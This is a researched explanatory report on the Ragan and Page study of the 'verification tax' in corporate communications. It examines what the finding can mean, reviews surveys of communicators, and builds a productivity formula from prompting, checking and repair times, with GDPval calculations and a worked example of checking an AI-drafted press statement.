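# The Ragan and Page study on AI's "verification tax": how checking AI work reduces the time it saves

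## What Ragan and Page reported

In November 2026 the publisher Ragan and the Arthur W. Page Society, two American organisations that serve corporate communicators, presented a joint study of AI and the communications profession. Communicators here are people who handle an organisation's public relations, internal communication or corporate statements. The study's headline finding is that the "verification tax", the time spent checking and repairing AI-generated work, frequently offsets the productivity gains people expect from AI.

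Ragan and Page presented the research at Ragan's Future of Communications Conference, held from 11 to 13 November in Austin, Texas. Their press release, dated 1 December, came more than two weeks later. The trade magazine Editor and Publisher posted it on 2 December as *New Ragan and Page research exposes AI's hidden "verification tax"* (2026).

### The two organisations

Ragan, in full Lawrence Ragan Communications, publishes news for communicators, trains them and runs conferences for them. Ragan's *Future of Communications Conference* (2026), the sales page for its Austin event, listed tickets at $2,945 to $3,895, depending on the type and how early the buyer paid. The recordings alone cost $1,999, and vendors paid $4,999 to register. Ragan was also looking for sponsors.

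Ragan also runs membership programmes, and it uses research to promote them. Ragan (2026) offers a free summary of its *State of AI & Communications* report but keeps the full 30 pages for members of two of its programmes, the Center for AI Strategy and the Communications Leadership Council. PR Daily's article on the same research, *The State of AI & Communications Report* (2026), included a line saying that the Center had brought readers the story.

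The Arthur W. Page Society, now called Page, is a professional association whose members are chief communications officers (CCOs), heads of public relations agencies and educators, according to the notes to its podcast, *The New CCO*. It also runs a blog and an annual conference. Page was already discussing AI before the study. A post on its blog about an AI session held ahead of the annual conference described a paradox, in which AI makes messages easier to create but harder to make matter.

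Both organisations have a stake in how a study like this comes out. One of the Austin workshops was titled "Anti-Workslop in the Agentic Era" ("workslop" is slang for AI-made work that looks finished and isn't). According to its description, it would show how leading brands build human review into AI-assisted editorial work. A finding that checking uses up the time AI saves helps sell that workshop, but it makes AI itself harder to sell. Ragan indirectly helps sell AI too, since the same conference gave technology vendors floor space to show their AI products and another workshop taught teams how to speed up adoption. On balance, these commercial interests are a reason to want to see the study's numbers, but a fairly weak reason to disbelieve its main finding.

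### The claims in the release

Ragan and Page define the verification tax as "the time required to fact-check and validate AI-generated work". The checking is needed because of hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that an AI model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to training and testing methods that reward a model for guessing when it is uncertain. In a communicator's draft, a hallucination might be a quotation that the chief executive never gave, or the wrong year for a merger. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported in May 2026 that the tools might be hallucinating less, but that the remaining errors are written in polished and very confident language.

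"Validate" presumably covers more than facts, since an accurate statement can still contradict what the company told its regulator last month. The definition leaves out rework, which means correcting, rewriting or redoing AI output that failed a check. Any sensible count has to include rework, because a communicator who spots a wrong figure usually fixes it on the spot, and nobody logs the finding and the fixing as separate jobs.

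The second claim concerns the job itself. According to the release, AI turns communicators into "reach strategists", who have to use their judgment and commercial sense to bring in more revenue and reduce the organisation's risks. "Reach" in this trade normally means the number of people who get a message. This claim deserves more suspicion than the first, because it is a recommendation about what communicators must do, and no survey or interview could establish that as a finding. It also matches what Ragan was already teaching. The conference page invited people to an event "where communicators become strategic power players", and the programme included a workshop on business fluency and a session on defending the communications budget before a chief financial officer. A study that moves the profession closer to revenue also suits Page, whose members run communications departments and agencies.

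The two claims are also in some tension, because an hour spent confirming names and figures in an AI draft is an hour the communicator cannot spend on strategy. They fit together if checking is where communicators use their judgment, for instance in deciding whether a true sentence is wise to publish. But then a large verification tax means that communicators are already doing the high-value work, and it is odd to call that a tax on their productivity. "Fact-check and validate" could describe either kind of checking, so it is unclear which reading Ragan and Page intend.

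Ragan and Page's last claim, made in the release, is that the challenges communicators describe "apply equally" to other functions, including legal. It is unclear whether Ragan and Page questioned any lawyers, so the claim is best read as an extrapolation from communicators to their colleagues. It is plausible, since communicators are responsible for what an organisation tells its employees, customers, investors and regulators, and a legal department also puts its name to documents that have to be right. But "equally" is doubtful. The time a check takes depends on what the checker has to look up and how serious a mistake would be, and there is no obvious reason for a contract and a staff newsletter to take equally long.

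### What "frequently offset" can mean

The gross time saving is the time a task takes by hand minus the time needed to get a draft from the AI. The net time saving is the gross saving minus the time spent checking and repairing that draft.

Suppose a communicator takes 90 minutes to write a press statement by hand, but can get a decent-looking draft from an AI model in 20 minutes, including second and third attempts at the prompt. Her gross saving is 70 minutes. If she then spends 40 minutes confirming the figures and rewriting two paragraphs, this verification tax leaves her a net saving of 30 minutes. If the checks take 70 minutes, she saves no time. If they take 85, she finishes 15 minutes later than if she had written the statement herself.

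The word "offset" fits all of these cases. To tell them apart one needs minutes, or at least a "partly" or an "entirely". Web searches in the first days of December 2026 turned up no fuller account of the study than the release, whose opening paragraphs state the finding without a sample size, a method or any number of minutes. (For comparison, PR Daily's *AI is here to stay* (2026), on an earlier Ragan survey, told readers that nearly 900 communicators had taken part.)

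"Frequently" is also unclear, because it doesn't specify what is being counted. In one team of ten, three people might lose all the time saved on every AI draft while the other seven lose none. In another, all ten might lose it on every third draft. If everyone writes the same number of drafts, the verification tax wipes out the saving on about a third of drafts in both teams. But a manager would want to know whether the problem lies with three people or their assignments, as in the first team, or with the tool, as in the second.

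The phrase "productivity gains promised by artificial intelligence" adds another complication. A promised gain can fail to appear because checking used up the time saved, or because the promise was too high and the drafts never saved much time. Only the first is a verification tax. Telling them apart requires measuring how much time AI saved before checking. People can rarely estimate this from memory, since they would have to know how long the same task would have taken them without AI.

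The release's only hint about method is its reference to the challenges that communicators "describe", which suggests that Ragan and Page worked at least partly from communicators' own accounts. The wording fits a questionnaire or interviews equally well, and either would produce people's estimates of their own time or gains rather than timed measurements. The date of the fieldwork also matters, because AI models changed a good deal during 2026 and answers from the spring would describe different tools from answers given in October.

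Ragan presented other research in Austin, and figures from it could be mistaken for those missing from the Page study. The opening session on 12 November offered data on how top executives see communications, from a separate collaboration with the research firm HarrisX, along with figures from Ragan's own benchmark report. Another session covered a survey that Ragan had run with PoliteMail, an email software company. Neither the agenda that Ragan had online over the summer nor its 6 October announcement of the final programme (Ragan, 2026) names a session on the Page study. This is only weak evidence that there was no such session, because the summer agenda still had untitled slots.

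The finding supports only the modest claim that checking AI work takes communicators enough time, often enough, for two organisations close to the profession to lead with it. It doesn't give a percentage, and it doesn't show that AI makes communicators slower overall, because the wording would fit whether checking frequently takes half of the time saved or all of it.

### Where the term comes from

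Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist of technology and work at the Oxford Internet Institute, used the term "verification tax" seven months before Ragan and Page. He based an argument about the whole economy on it in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026), which Project Syndicate published on 27 April 2026 and the Taipei Times and Social Europe soon reprinted. Frey introduces the term with "Call it the verification tax" and credits nobody else, but others could easily have combined two such ordinary words before him.

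Frey contrasts generative AI with earlier computer tools. Spreadsheets, email and the web made it faster to calculate and to find things, and the results were as good as those of the slower methods they replaced. A spreadsheet could pass on a bad input, but it did not make up arithmetic, and a search engine did not make up sources. Generative AI produces the finished work, such as a memo or computer code, and its mistakes can look right. Someone with the expertise that the AI was meant to replace therefore has to check it. Frey concludes that where someone is accountable for the outcome, AI output is only a draft. Net productivity is then the time saved in generating the draft minus the time spent making sure it can be trusted.

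That is effectively the net time saving. Frey's wording is also more careful than the release's, because he separates partial from complete offsets when he writes that checking "partly—and sometimes entirely" offsets the time saved. He contrasts two studies. In a large study of customer support, where the tasks were standard and a bad answer was easy to recognise, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average. In a randomized trial (an experiment that assigns people or tasks by chance to work with or without AI), experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with it. Frey attributes the difference to how serious mistakes are and how easily a person can see whether the output is correct.

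Communications probably falls somewhere in the middle of that scale, since a reader can check the date in a press release in a minute but has no quick way to tell whether the second paragraph will anger the staff. Frey doesn't discuss the profession. He lists law, medicine, regulated finance, engineering and public policy as fields in which somebody is accountable for the result. If the Ragan and Page finding holds up, it adds communications to that list, based on a report by organisations within the profession.

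Frey offers an example to support the legal side of their extrapolation. In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court that contained invented citations and other AI errors. Opposing counsel, not the firm's own review, caught them. Frey also worries that firms that hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI writes the first draft will eventually have fewer people able to check one. He supports these arguments with other people's studies and did not measure a verification tax himself.

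He credits part of the reasoning to the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, who argue that once AI makes doing the work nearly free, people's capacity to verify it becomes the scarce resource. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a paper from February 2026, models a similar idea formally. In the model, each task has a cost to automate and a separate cost to verify, and the cost of verification must stay within a budget.

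The phrase and variants of it appeared in several trades through the rest of 2026. In June Optimizely (2026), which sells marketing software, told marketers that they faced a "revision tax". Gaetano (2026), in *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, reported in July that the accounting-software company Sage was using "verification tax" for the checking that finance staff do. In September *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on software development, defined the term as a ratio of costs. The name was therefore in fairly wide use by the time Ragan and Page presented their study, and communicators who recognised their own experience in it may have met it elsewhere first.

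The problem is much older than the term "verification tax." In the opinion piece *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (Kansas Press Association, November 2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer who studies how people work with automated decision aids, prefers the term "verification burden" and counts mental effort as well as time. She cites a 1985 paper by David Woods, also a cognitive engineer, describing what he called the responsibility-authority double bind, in which automation makes the decisions in practice but a human is still responsible for them. Her present-day example is an executive assistant who drafts itineraries and briefings with AI and has caught enough mistakes to now set aside time to check each one.

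## What earlier surveys of communicators found

Well before it presented the verification-tax study with Page, Ragan asked communicators whether AI saves them time, and about a third said no. It published that figure in April 2026, in its 2026 Communications Benchmark Report. Several other organisations surveyed the profession between late 2025 and the autumn of 2026. Most of them asked how much people use AI and about its benefits, but asked much less about the work of checking it.

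### How many communicators save time

Ragan's news site PR Daily previewed the Benchmark report, describing it as a survey of "nearly 900" communicators in internal and external roles. About two-thirds said AI was saving them time, and 32% said it was not. When Ragan (2026) released the report on 29 April, it described the sample as "more than 800", and a few percentages had changed, though not by enough to matter.

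PR Daily wrote that the reasons for the missing savings were unclear. It suggested that some teams might use AI rarely or inefficiently, and pointed to a Harvard Business Review article that mentions the time workers spend correcting AI output. Ragan's editors had already raised correction as a possible cause in the spring, but they had no figures of their own on it.

The verification tax could explain why some of the 32% save no time, but only those who use AI and spend everything they saved on checks and repairs. If Ragan put the question to everybody, the 32% also includes communicators who never use AI, and estimates of how many there are differ widely. Ragan (2026) announced in March that 98% of the communications executives in its State of AI & Communications survey used AI in some fashion, and nearly 75% used it regularly. Muck Rack (2026), which sells software to public relations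 (PR) teams, surveyed 564 PR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in PR* and found that only 76% used generative AI. On Ragan's figure, non-users account for 2 of the 32 points, and about 30% of communicators use AI without saving time. On Muck Rack's figure, non-users could account for 24 points, which leaves 8%.

Another Muck Rack result supports the lower number. Of the PR professionals who use AI, 93% said it speeds up their work. That is about 71% of everyone surveyed, close to Ragan's two-thirds. Ragan's 98% may also be too high, because a survey from its Center for AI Strategy probably attracted people who were already interested in AI. But "speeds up" is looser than "saves time", and a writer could say AI sped up their work even if a fast first draft then took an hour to check.

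If "offset" in the Ragan and Page finding means that checking cancels all the time a communicator saves, these figures suggest that this was true of at most 30% of communicators in the spring, and possibly of fewer than 10%. Some of that group will have saved no time for other reasons. If it means that checking takes up part of the time saved, it could still apply to all of the two-thirds who came out ahead. The figures are self-reported, so the upper limit is approximate.

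How much checking communicators have to do also depends on what they use AI for. In Ragan's March survey, more than 85% used it for brainstorming, 75.7% for creating content and 61.7% for research. Discarding a bad idea takes a few seconds, but somebody has to check a research summary before it is useful. Fewer than 20% saw AI integrated into their regular workflows and their organisation's strategy. Arunima Krishna, a lead researcher on an earlier survey by Boston University and the magazine PRWeek, said in Boston University's *Caution With AI Among PR Pros* (2025) that practitioners reported fairly low use of generative AI for most of their job functions. Near-universal adoption can therefore coexist with small time savings and a small verification tax, because many people don't give AI much work.

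### Can 96% be positive if 32% save no time?

Another Ragan survey seems to give much more positive results. Working with Ragan, the research firm HarrisX surveyed 400 US executives between August and October 2025, including 125 chief executives and 275 communications leaders. According to HarrisX's *AI Is Reshaping the Communications Industry* (2025), 95% of their organisations used AI in communications work, and 96% of those reported a positive impact. Ragan presented the results at its 2025 Future of Communications Conference, a year before it presented the verification tax at the same event.

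The two results don't conflict, partly because the respondents had different jobs. Nearly a third of the HarrisX sample were CEOs, who see the finished work but probably not the time someone spent checking it. The Benchmark survey went to communicators in general, presumably including many of the people who do the checking.

The questions also differed. HarrisX's figure concerns AI's effect on an organisation's communications work, which can be positive even if AI saves no time. In Muck Rack's survey, 82% of PR professionals who use AI said that it improves the quality of their work, and 86% used it for editing and refining. Someone who asks an AI model to review her finished draft and accepts half of its suggestions spends extra time but gets a better text. About 91% of the full HarrisX sample, which includes organisations that don't use AI, reported a positive impact. If the same people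 had answered both Ragan surveys, at least 23% of them would have had to report a positive effect but no time saved, which seems quite believable.

HarrisX asked communications leaders one question that was closer to time savings, and 70% said that AI helps them do their jobs "more effectively and efficiently". That is close to the Benchmark's two-thirds, with a margin of error of about six points for 275 respondents. The question combines effectiveness with efficiency, so the match may be partly luck, but the 70% is a better guide to time savings than the 96%.

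Executives also may not see the work up close. In the HarrisX survey, 30% said AI already does more than half of their organisation's communications work. A few months later, fewer than 20% of respondents to Ragan's March survey saw AI integrated into regular workflows. The samples differ, and "done by AI" could mean that AI was used on the text at some point, but the executives' figure still looks too high.

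### Where the saved time goes

Communicators who save time mostly use it to produce more. In the Benchmark report, 50% were using AI to create more content (49% in PR Daily's preview). Ragan found that 29% were putting the time into strategy and 24% into measurement and analysis, and only 5% said AI was reducing headcount. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all respondents or only of those who save time. If they cover all respondents, nearly three-quarters of those who save time may be producing more content. If they cover only those who save time, the ones producing more content make up about a third of all communicators.

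Other surveys had similar findings. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases for a fee, surveyed 1,016 communications and marketing professionals in 30 countries in September and October 2026. Everything-PR's *PR Newswire Press Release Report* (2026) says that 70% used generative AI to help create press releases, up from 57% a year earlier. They most often used it for an outline or a first draft, but also to add pull quotes and to adapt a release for different audiences. An AI model can write five versions of a release in hardly more time than one, but someone still has to read all five and confirm that executives agreed to the quotes attributed to them.

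Producing more work can make the verification tax feel heavier even when AI saves time on every piece. The communicator in the earlier example needs 90 minutes to write a statement by hand and 60 with AI, including 40 for checking and repair. Ten statements used to take 15 hours of her week, and now they take ten. If she spends the five spare hours on more statements, she finishes fifteen in the same 15 hours and spends ten of those hours on checking and repair. If asked whether AI saves her time, she could truthfully say yes, because each statement takes less time, or no, because her week is as long as before. Her output has risen by half, but a question about time alone would miss that. Some of the 32% may be in her position.

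Half of communicators were using AI to produce more, and fewer than a third were putting time into strategy. The "reach strategist" in the Ragan and Page release was therefore at best an ambition for most of the profession in the spring.

### BCG's estimate of what is possible

The largest promised savings come from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sells companies advice on reorganising their work around AI. In *Corporate Comms Is Playing Catch Up on AI*, BCG's chief communications officer, Russell Dubner (2026), puts the possible productivity gains in corporate communications at 26% to 36% for single tasks, such as drafting a social media post, and at 34% to 47% for whole processes, such as running a campaign.

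These figures are modelled, not measured by timing communicators at work. Dubner (2025) explains in *The GenAI Transformation of the Communications Function* that BCG first estimated how many people hold each common job title, partly from LinkedIn profiles. An AI model then broke typical job descriptions down into tasks. BCG rated each task on eight factors, including how repetitive it is and how much harm an error would do. It used these ratings and its experience with clients to place each task's "potential time reduction" on a seven-point scale.

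BCG's model accounts for checking only indirectly. BCG treats tasks where mistakes are serious as harder to automate, which lowers the estimate, but none of the steps it describes subtracts the time a person would spend reading the output. This omission could be large, since BCG places more than 80% of communications work in categories where people and AI share a task or a person supervises the AI. The 26% to 36% estimate may therefore be closer to the time saved before checking is subtracted than after.

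BCG also surveyed more than 200 communications leaders at large companies, but Dubner's article states the results more strongly than the slides do. The article reports that more than 70% of the leaders are "not capturing" gains at the task level. In the slides, *(Gen)AI Adoption in Corporate Affairs & Communications* (Dubner, 2026), the figure is 72%, and it refers to teams that do not reach the function's potential. A team that saves 10% of its time falls short of a 26% potential but still saves time, so this result is compatible with the two-thirds in Ragan's Benchmark.

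The leaders' most common explanation for slow progress was that they lacked the skill to redesign how their teams work, and another was a shortage of AI skills. None of the main categories in the published results is about accuracy or checking, although one leader quoted under "other" mentioned being cautious because of risk. This is weak evidence against a large verification tax, because more than half of the leaders also lacked confidence in their ability to measure and communicate AI's value, and people who can't measure the gain are unlikely to know what is reducing it. The leaders broadly agreed with Ragan's respondents about how the savings were used. BCG found that the gains mostly went into doing more, while 8% of leaders reinvested them in their teams' capabilities and 12% planned to cut staff within a year.

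BCG offers its own communications department as proof that the savings are real. BCG's *How AI Is Transforming the Communications Function* (2025) reports that the firm's staff already save 26% to 36% of their time, which is suspicious because the model gave exactly the same range for potential savings. The report's more concrete claim is that AI freed up the equivalent of 13 full-time posts. PR Daily's *How to turn GenAI into real productivity gains* adds that the first changes freed up ten of these and later refinements the rest, and that technologists and outside experts helped the teams design prompts and monitor the outputs for accuracy. Neither account gives the size of the department or makes clear whether BCG deducted those experts' hours. If it didn't, the reported savings leave out some of the verification tax.

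### Which surveys asked about checking

Neither the published results of the Benchmark, State of AI, HarrisX and BCG surveys nor the figures PR Newswire has released openly include a question about time spent checking AI work. Ragan's full reports are only available to members, so it may have asked about this without saying so publicly.

*AI is here*, by Kim, Kothari and Werner, reports on a survey and focus groups with PR professionals. The Arthur W. Page Center at Penn State University funded the work; the Page Society, a separate organisation, republished the article. Practitioners saw AI as a way to be more productive and used it to start drafts, but they were not confident in its accuracy. They complained, especially those at small agencies, of weak local context and errors on specialised subjects. Yet 76.9% used AI most or all of the time. People who rely on a tool that much and distrust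 its facts have to check a lot or accept some risk, but Kim and colleagues give no figures on how much time the checking takes.

In *Do Communication Managers Trust AI Fact-Checking*, Hunt, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 communication managers to study their use of AI-powered tools to verify content, and how ethical judgment and the tools' credibility relate to that use. Using AI to verify content is a different subject from the hours a team spends checking its own AI drafts.

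The closest earlier survey was Muck Rack's, which asked about editing. In December 2025, 98% of PR professionals who use AI told Muck Rack they always or often edit the text it generates. The edits seem to be getting lighter. In late 2023, 61% typically had to change most of the text and 30% only a few paragraphs, according to MarketingProfs' *The State of Generative AI Use in Public Relations*. Two years later the shares were 45% and 44%. The 45% refers to people who edit most of the text they get, although *In Brief* (2026), from the trade association PRSA, describes it as the proportion of AI content that needs editing. Muck Rack (2025) attributed an earlier fall in the same figure to better AI. Muck Rack also warns that changes in its wording make most comparisons between years unreliable, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though the direction is probably right.

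Editing, however, is only the rework part of the verification tax, which also includes checking. A communicator may spend twenty minutes confirming six figures and have nothing to edit because they are all correct. As AI drafts improve, she will have fewer sentences to fix, but she will still have to check them to know which are sound. Lighter edits are therefore good evidence that repairs take less time than they did in 2023, but we can't infer much from them about how long checking takes. Communicators also aren't ready to stop checking. Nine in ten of Muck Rack's respondents said they were uncomfortable with letting an AI agent act for them without human review.

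## How checking time enters the productivity sum

Since editing is only part of the verification tax, an estimate of what AI saves has to count checking and repair separately. A simple version needs five quantities:

- H, the time the task takes by hand
- P, the time it takes to prompt the AI and get a draft
- V, the time it takes to check the draft
- q, the chance that the draft needs repair
- F, the time a repair takes

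A communicator spends P and V on every draft but F only on those that need repair, which comes to qF per draft on average. This gives:

- Time with AI = P + V + qF
- Gross time saving = H − P
- Net time saving = H − P − V − qF
- Verification tax as a share of the gross saving = (V + qF) / (H − P)

### An invented press release

Suppose a press release takes 120 minutes to write by hand. Getting a draft from an AI model takes 15 minutes and checking it takes 40. Three drafts in ten need repair, which takes an hour. (All these numbers are invented.)

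Repairs then add 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, so a release takes 15 + 40 + 18 = 73 minutes with AI. The gross saving is 105 minutes and the net saving is 47. Checking and repairs take up the other 58 minutes, so the verification tax is 55%.

The 73 minutes is an average. Seven in ten releases take 55 minutes, which saves more than an hour, while the other three take 115 minutes and save only five. The tax is 38% on the good drafts and 95% on the bad ones, so a communicator's opinion of AI may depend on which kind she got last. *Queue & AI* (2026), a paper on how AI affects whole workflows, recommends that productivity studies report the full spread of times as well as the average.

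With the other values fixed, AI stops saving time when the check takes 120 − 15 − 18 = 87 minutes, a bit more than twice the 40 in the example. Repairs are much less of a threat to the saving. Even if every draft needed one, the release would take 115 minutes, still slightly less than by hand. At a repair rate of three in ten, a repair would have to take 217 minutes to cancel the saving, and a sensible person would throw the draft away and start again long before that. Prompting would cancel the saving only if she spent 62 minutes on it.

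Checking also limits how much a better AI model can help. Even if every draft were perfect, the communicator would still need 55 minutes to get and check one, which makes her about 2.2 times as fast as by hand. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives this ceiling, H / (P + V), from almost the same sum. The ceiling is a version of Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the part of a job a tool can't speed up limits the speed of the whole job.

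### What the sum assumes

H has to include any checking that a text written without AI would get. If a colleague normally spends 15 minutes proofreading each release, and the 120 minutes don't include this, then H is 135 minutes. The net saving rises to 62 minutes and the tax falls to 48%. People can easily leave this out because they notice the checking they do on AI drafts but tend to treat the checking they always did as part of writing.

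The sum also treats V and q as separate, but in practice they affect each other. Lijo multiplies the chance that a draft contains an error by the chance that the check finds it, and the chance of finding it rises with the time spent checking. A communicator who skims the release for five minutes and finds nothing will finish in 20 minutes, with an apparent tax of 5%. Any errors that reach the audience take up time that the sum doesn't count.

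People can also check less when drafts are more reliable. In Lijo's model, a worker knows the error rate and weighs the time a check takes against the harm a mistake would do. Each tenfold drop in the error rate then cuts checking time by the same number of minutes, until checking is no longer worth it. If finding an error that is there takes five minutes on average, the cut is about 11.5 minutes. Going from one bad draft in ten to one in a hundred therefore saves as much checking time as going from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, although the first step prevents ten times as many bad drafts.

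I would not lean on the exact curve.

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked either everything or nothing in 96% of cases. The broader point is more plausible: repair time falls in proportion to the error rate, while checking time falls more slowly.

### The same release with a tax of 3.9

Some definitions of the verification tax use a different denominator. *Beyond Code Generation*, the September 2026 paper on software development, divides the cost of checking and rework by the cost of generation. Checking includes automated tests, human review and security checks. Generation includes the AI model, the context it needs and running the agent.

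By analogy, the press release has a tax of 58 / 15, or about 3.9. The 58 minutes are unchanged, but anyone who read 3.9 as a share of the time saved would conclude that AI made the communicator far slower. Readers therefore need to know the denominator before comparing figures from different sources. The word "offset" in the release that Editor and Publisher posted suggests that Ragan and Page compare the tax with the gains.

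The ratio can also rise when AI saves more time. If the communicator learns to get her draft in five minutes instead of 15, her net saving grows from 47 minutes to 57, but the ratio rises from 3.9 to 11.6. The tax as a share of the gross saving falls from 55% to 50%, so this share is the better guide to whether AI saves time. The ratio is more useful for planning, because a team can use it to estimate how much checking time it will need from the time it spends generating work.

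*Beyond Code Generation* warns that a low ratio can be dangerous if teams reach it by skipping tests or approving work without really reviewing it. The five-minute skim of the press release, for example, would bring the ratio down to 0.3. A high ratio can mean that the AI produces weak work, that the organisation demands redundant checks, or that the task is risky enough to warrant lengthy checking. The paper suggests making checking faster while keeping reliability the same.

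### OpenAI's calculation

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, apply a similar sum to real tasks. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, and the calculation covers 220 of its tasks. In the simplest scenario, an expert tries the AI model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

M + R + (1 − w)H

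M is the model's working time, R is the review time, and w is the share of comparisons in which expert graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's. M replaces P in the terms used above, R replaces V, and 1 − w replaces q. A repair takes as long as the original task, so F equals H.

Experts estimated that the tasks took them 404 minutes by hand on average, and other experts validated the estimates. The researchers used monitoring software to measure review time, which was 109 minutes. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes per task and had a win rate of 39%. Counting review and the tasks the expert has to redo, the expected time with GPT-5 is about 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. Without review and redoing, GPT-5 looks 90 times as fast as the expert. The older GPT-4o had a win rate of only 12.5%, and trying it first would have added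 about an hour to the expert's time.

AI saves time in this scenario only if the win rate w is greater than (M + R) / H, or about 28%. Communicators may have lost time by using AI in 2025, since The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) put GPT-5's win rate on plain-text tasks at 22%. The comparison is rough because plain-text tasks may take less time to write and review than the average GDPval task.

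GPT-5's results also show how much the choice of denominator matters. Review and redoing use up 89% of the gross time saving. They cost about $306 per task, while running the model cost about 76 cents. The ratio in *Beyond Code Generation*, which divides the first cost by the second, would be roughly 400.

The assumption that F equals H, meaning that a repair takes as long as a full redo, is probably too harsh. When other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only the work in those two categories, at most about 18% of the total, they would be around 2.2 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it. Lijo varies the repair time from nothing to a full redo and gets speedups from 1.12 to 3.56 times. The top of that range depends almost entirely on review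 time.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the time spent reviewing a human's work and the chance that the human's work is also inadequate, both of which make AI look worse. They also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, and that omission makes AI look better.

Prompting time is missing too. M starts from a finished prompt, but in an office somebody has to work out what the task is and write it down. When the researchers shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, so saving time on P can raise q. The review time is also an imperfect substitute for V, because it comes from graders who were comparing pieces of work. A grader can pick the better of two documents without confirming every quotation, which a communicator would have to do before publishing one.

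Newer models do much better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a GDPval score of 84.9% for that model, which has since been superseded. This counts ties as well as wins, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 39%. With that score in the formula and the other times unchanged, the expected time falls to about 175 minutes, and the expert works 2.3 times as fast as by hand. Redoing failed work takes 61 minutes on average, down from 246, but review still takes 109, so its share of the verification tax rises from less than a third to almost two-thirds.

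People still have to repair some AI work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

### Short routine texts and long factual ones

Which of the five quantities matters most depends on the text. The table compares the press release with two other invented examples, a notice about holiday opening hours and a background paper with 60 factual statements that each take four minutes to trace to a source. All times are in minutes.

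| | Notice | Press release | Background paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time by hand (H) | 15 | 120 | 600 |
| Prompting and drafting (P) | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Checking (V) | 3 | 40 | 240 |
| Chance of repair (q) | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Repair time (F) | 5 | 60 | 60 |
| Time with AI | 9 | 73 | 312 |
| Net saving | 6 | 47 | 288 |
| Verification tax | 40% | 55% | 49% |
| Gain from halving P | 2.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
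| Gain from halving V | 1.5 | 20 | 120 |
| Gain from halving q or F | 0.5 | 9 | 21 |

Prompting matters most for the notice. The communicator can check the dates at a glance, but a couple of extra attempts at the prompt could use up the six minutes she saves. Reusing a saved prompt for every notice would help her more than a more accurate model would.

For the background paper, checking time matters far more than any other factor. Halving it saves two hours, compared with 21 minutes for halving repair time. AI stops saving time once each statement takes 8.8 minutes to trace, which could easily happen if the sources are hard to find.

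A long text is also more likely to need repair, even if the AI is equally accurate on every statement. If each statement has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a release with six statements has an 11% chance of containing at least one error. For the paper with 60, the chance is 70%. GDPval's results are consistent with this. Models had their highest win rates on tasks of under two hours and did steadily worse as tasks got longer.

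The mix of texts also affects the total. Suppose prompting for a notice takes 12 minutes instead of five, so each notice takes a minute longer with AI than by hand. A team that writes 50 notices and one background paper then loses time on 50 of its 51 texts but still saves about four hours overall. Lijo gives a statistical example of the same pattern, in which AI makes the typical task take about 10% longer but cuts total hours by about 10%. So even if checking often cancels the whole saving on a text, which is one reading of the Ragan and Page finding, a communications department could still save time overall.

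A simulation from another field also suggests that human time matters more than the cost of repairs, at least when the AI is accurate. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) models teams that investigate cybersecurity alerts. Its formula combines prompting and checking into one quantity, and analysts redo the whole task, with an added penalty, whenever the AI is wrong. With the most accurate models and low uncertainty, removing the penalty raised the upfront investment that a team could justify from about 10% of its operating costs to 20%. Giving the AI full autonomy raised it to between 80% and 90%. But the simulation assumes that somebody catches every wrong answer, which is hard to reconcile with full autonomy, so the 80% to 90% figure is probably too high.

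Length is only a rough guide to checking time. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific research, argues that checking time depends on how new the content is, what evidence is available, how much the checker knows and how serious a mistake would be. A two-sentence statement about a lawsuit might take ten minutes to write and an hour to check. But a statement written without AI would need most of that checking too, so only the extra minutes that the AI draft requires reduce the time AI saves.

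## Why AI-generated work takes long to check

To tell which minutes of checking are extra, it helps to follow one check from start to finish. Suppose a packaging company wants to announce that its factories use less water than they did in 2020, and a communicator asks an AI model for a 250-word statement. The draft reads well. According to it, the company has cut its water use by 30%, met its target two years early and was the first in its industry to do so. The draft also mentions a state law on industrial water use and includes two quotations, one from the company's head of operations and one from an environmental charity that praises the company. (All of this is invented.)

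### Checking one statement

1. The communicator lists the factual claims. There are about a dozen, and some are easy to miss because they consist of a single word, such as "first" or "early".
2. She traces each claim to a source. The 30% should match the company's meter readings, and the target should appear in an old sustainability report. If the AI supplied links, she has to open them. As Celik and Al-Hashimi point out in *Managing Verification Debt*, attaching a source to a claim doesn't establish anything until someone has read the source.
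3. She confirms the figures and quotations. She recalculates the 30%, asks the head of operations whether he accepts the words the AI wrote for him, and looks for the charity's praise in something the charity published.
4. She looks for missing context. It turns out that the company sold its thirstiest mill in 2023, so most of the "cut" is water that another company now uses. Every sentence could be true and the statement would still mislead.
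5. She gets approval from the person who answers for the statement, probably the chief communications officer, with a lawyer's advice on the sentence about the law.

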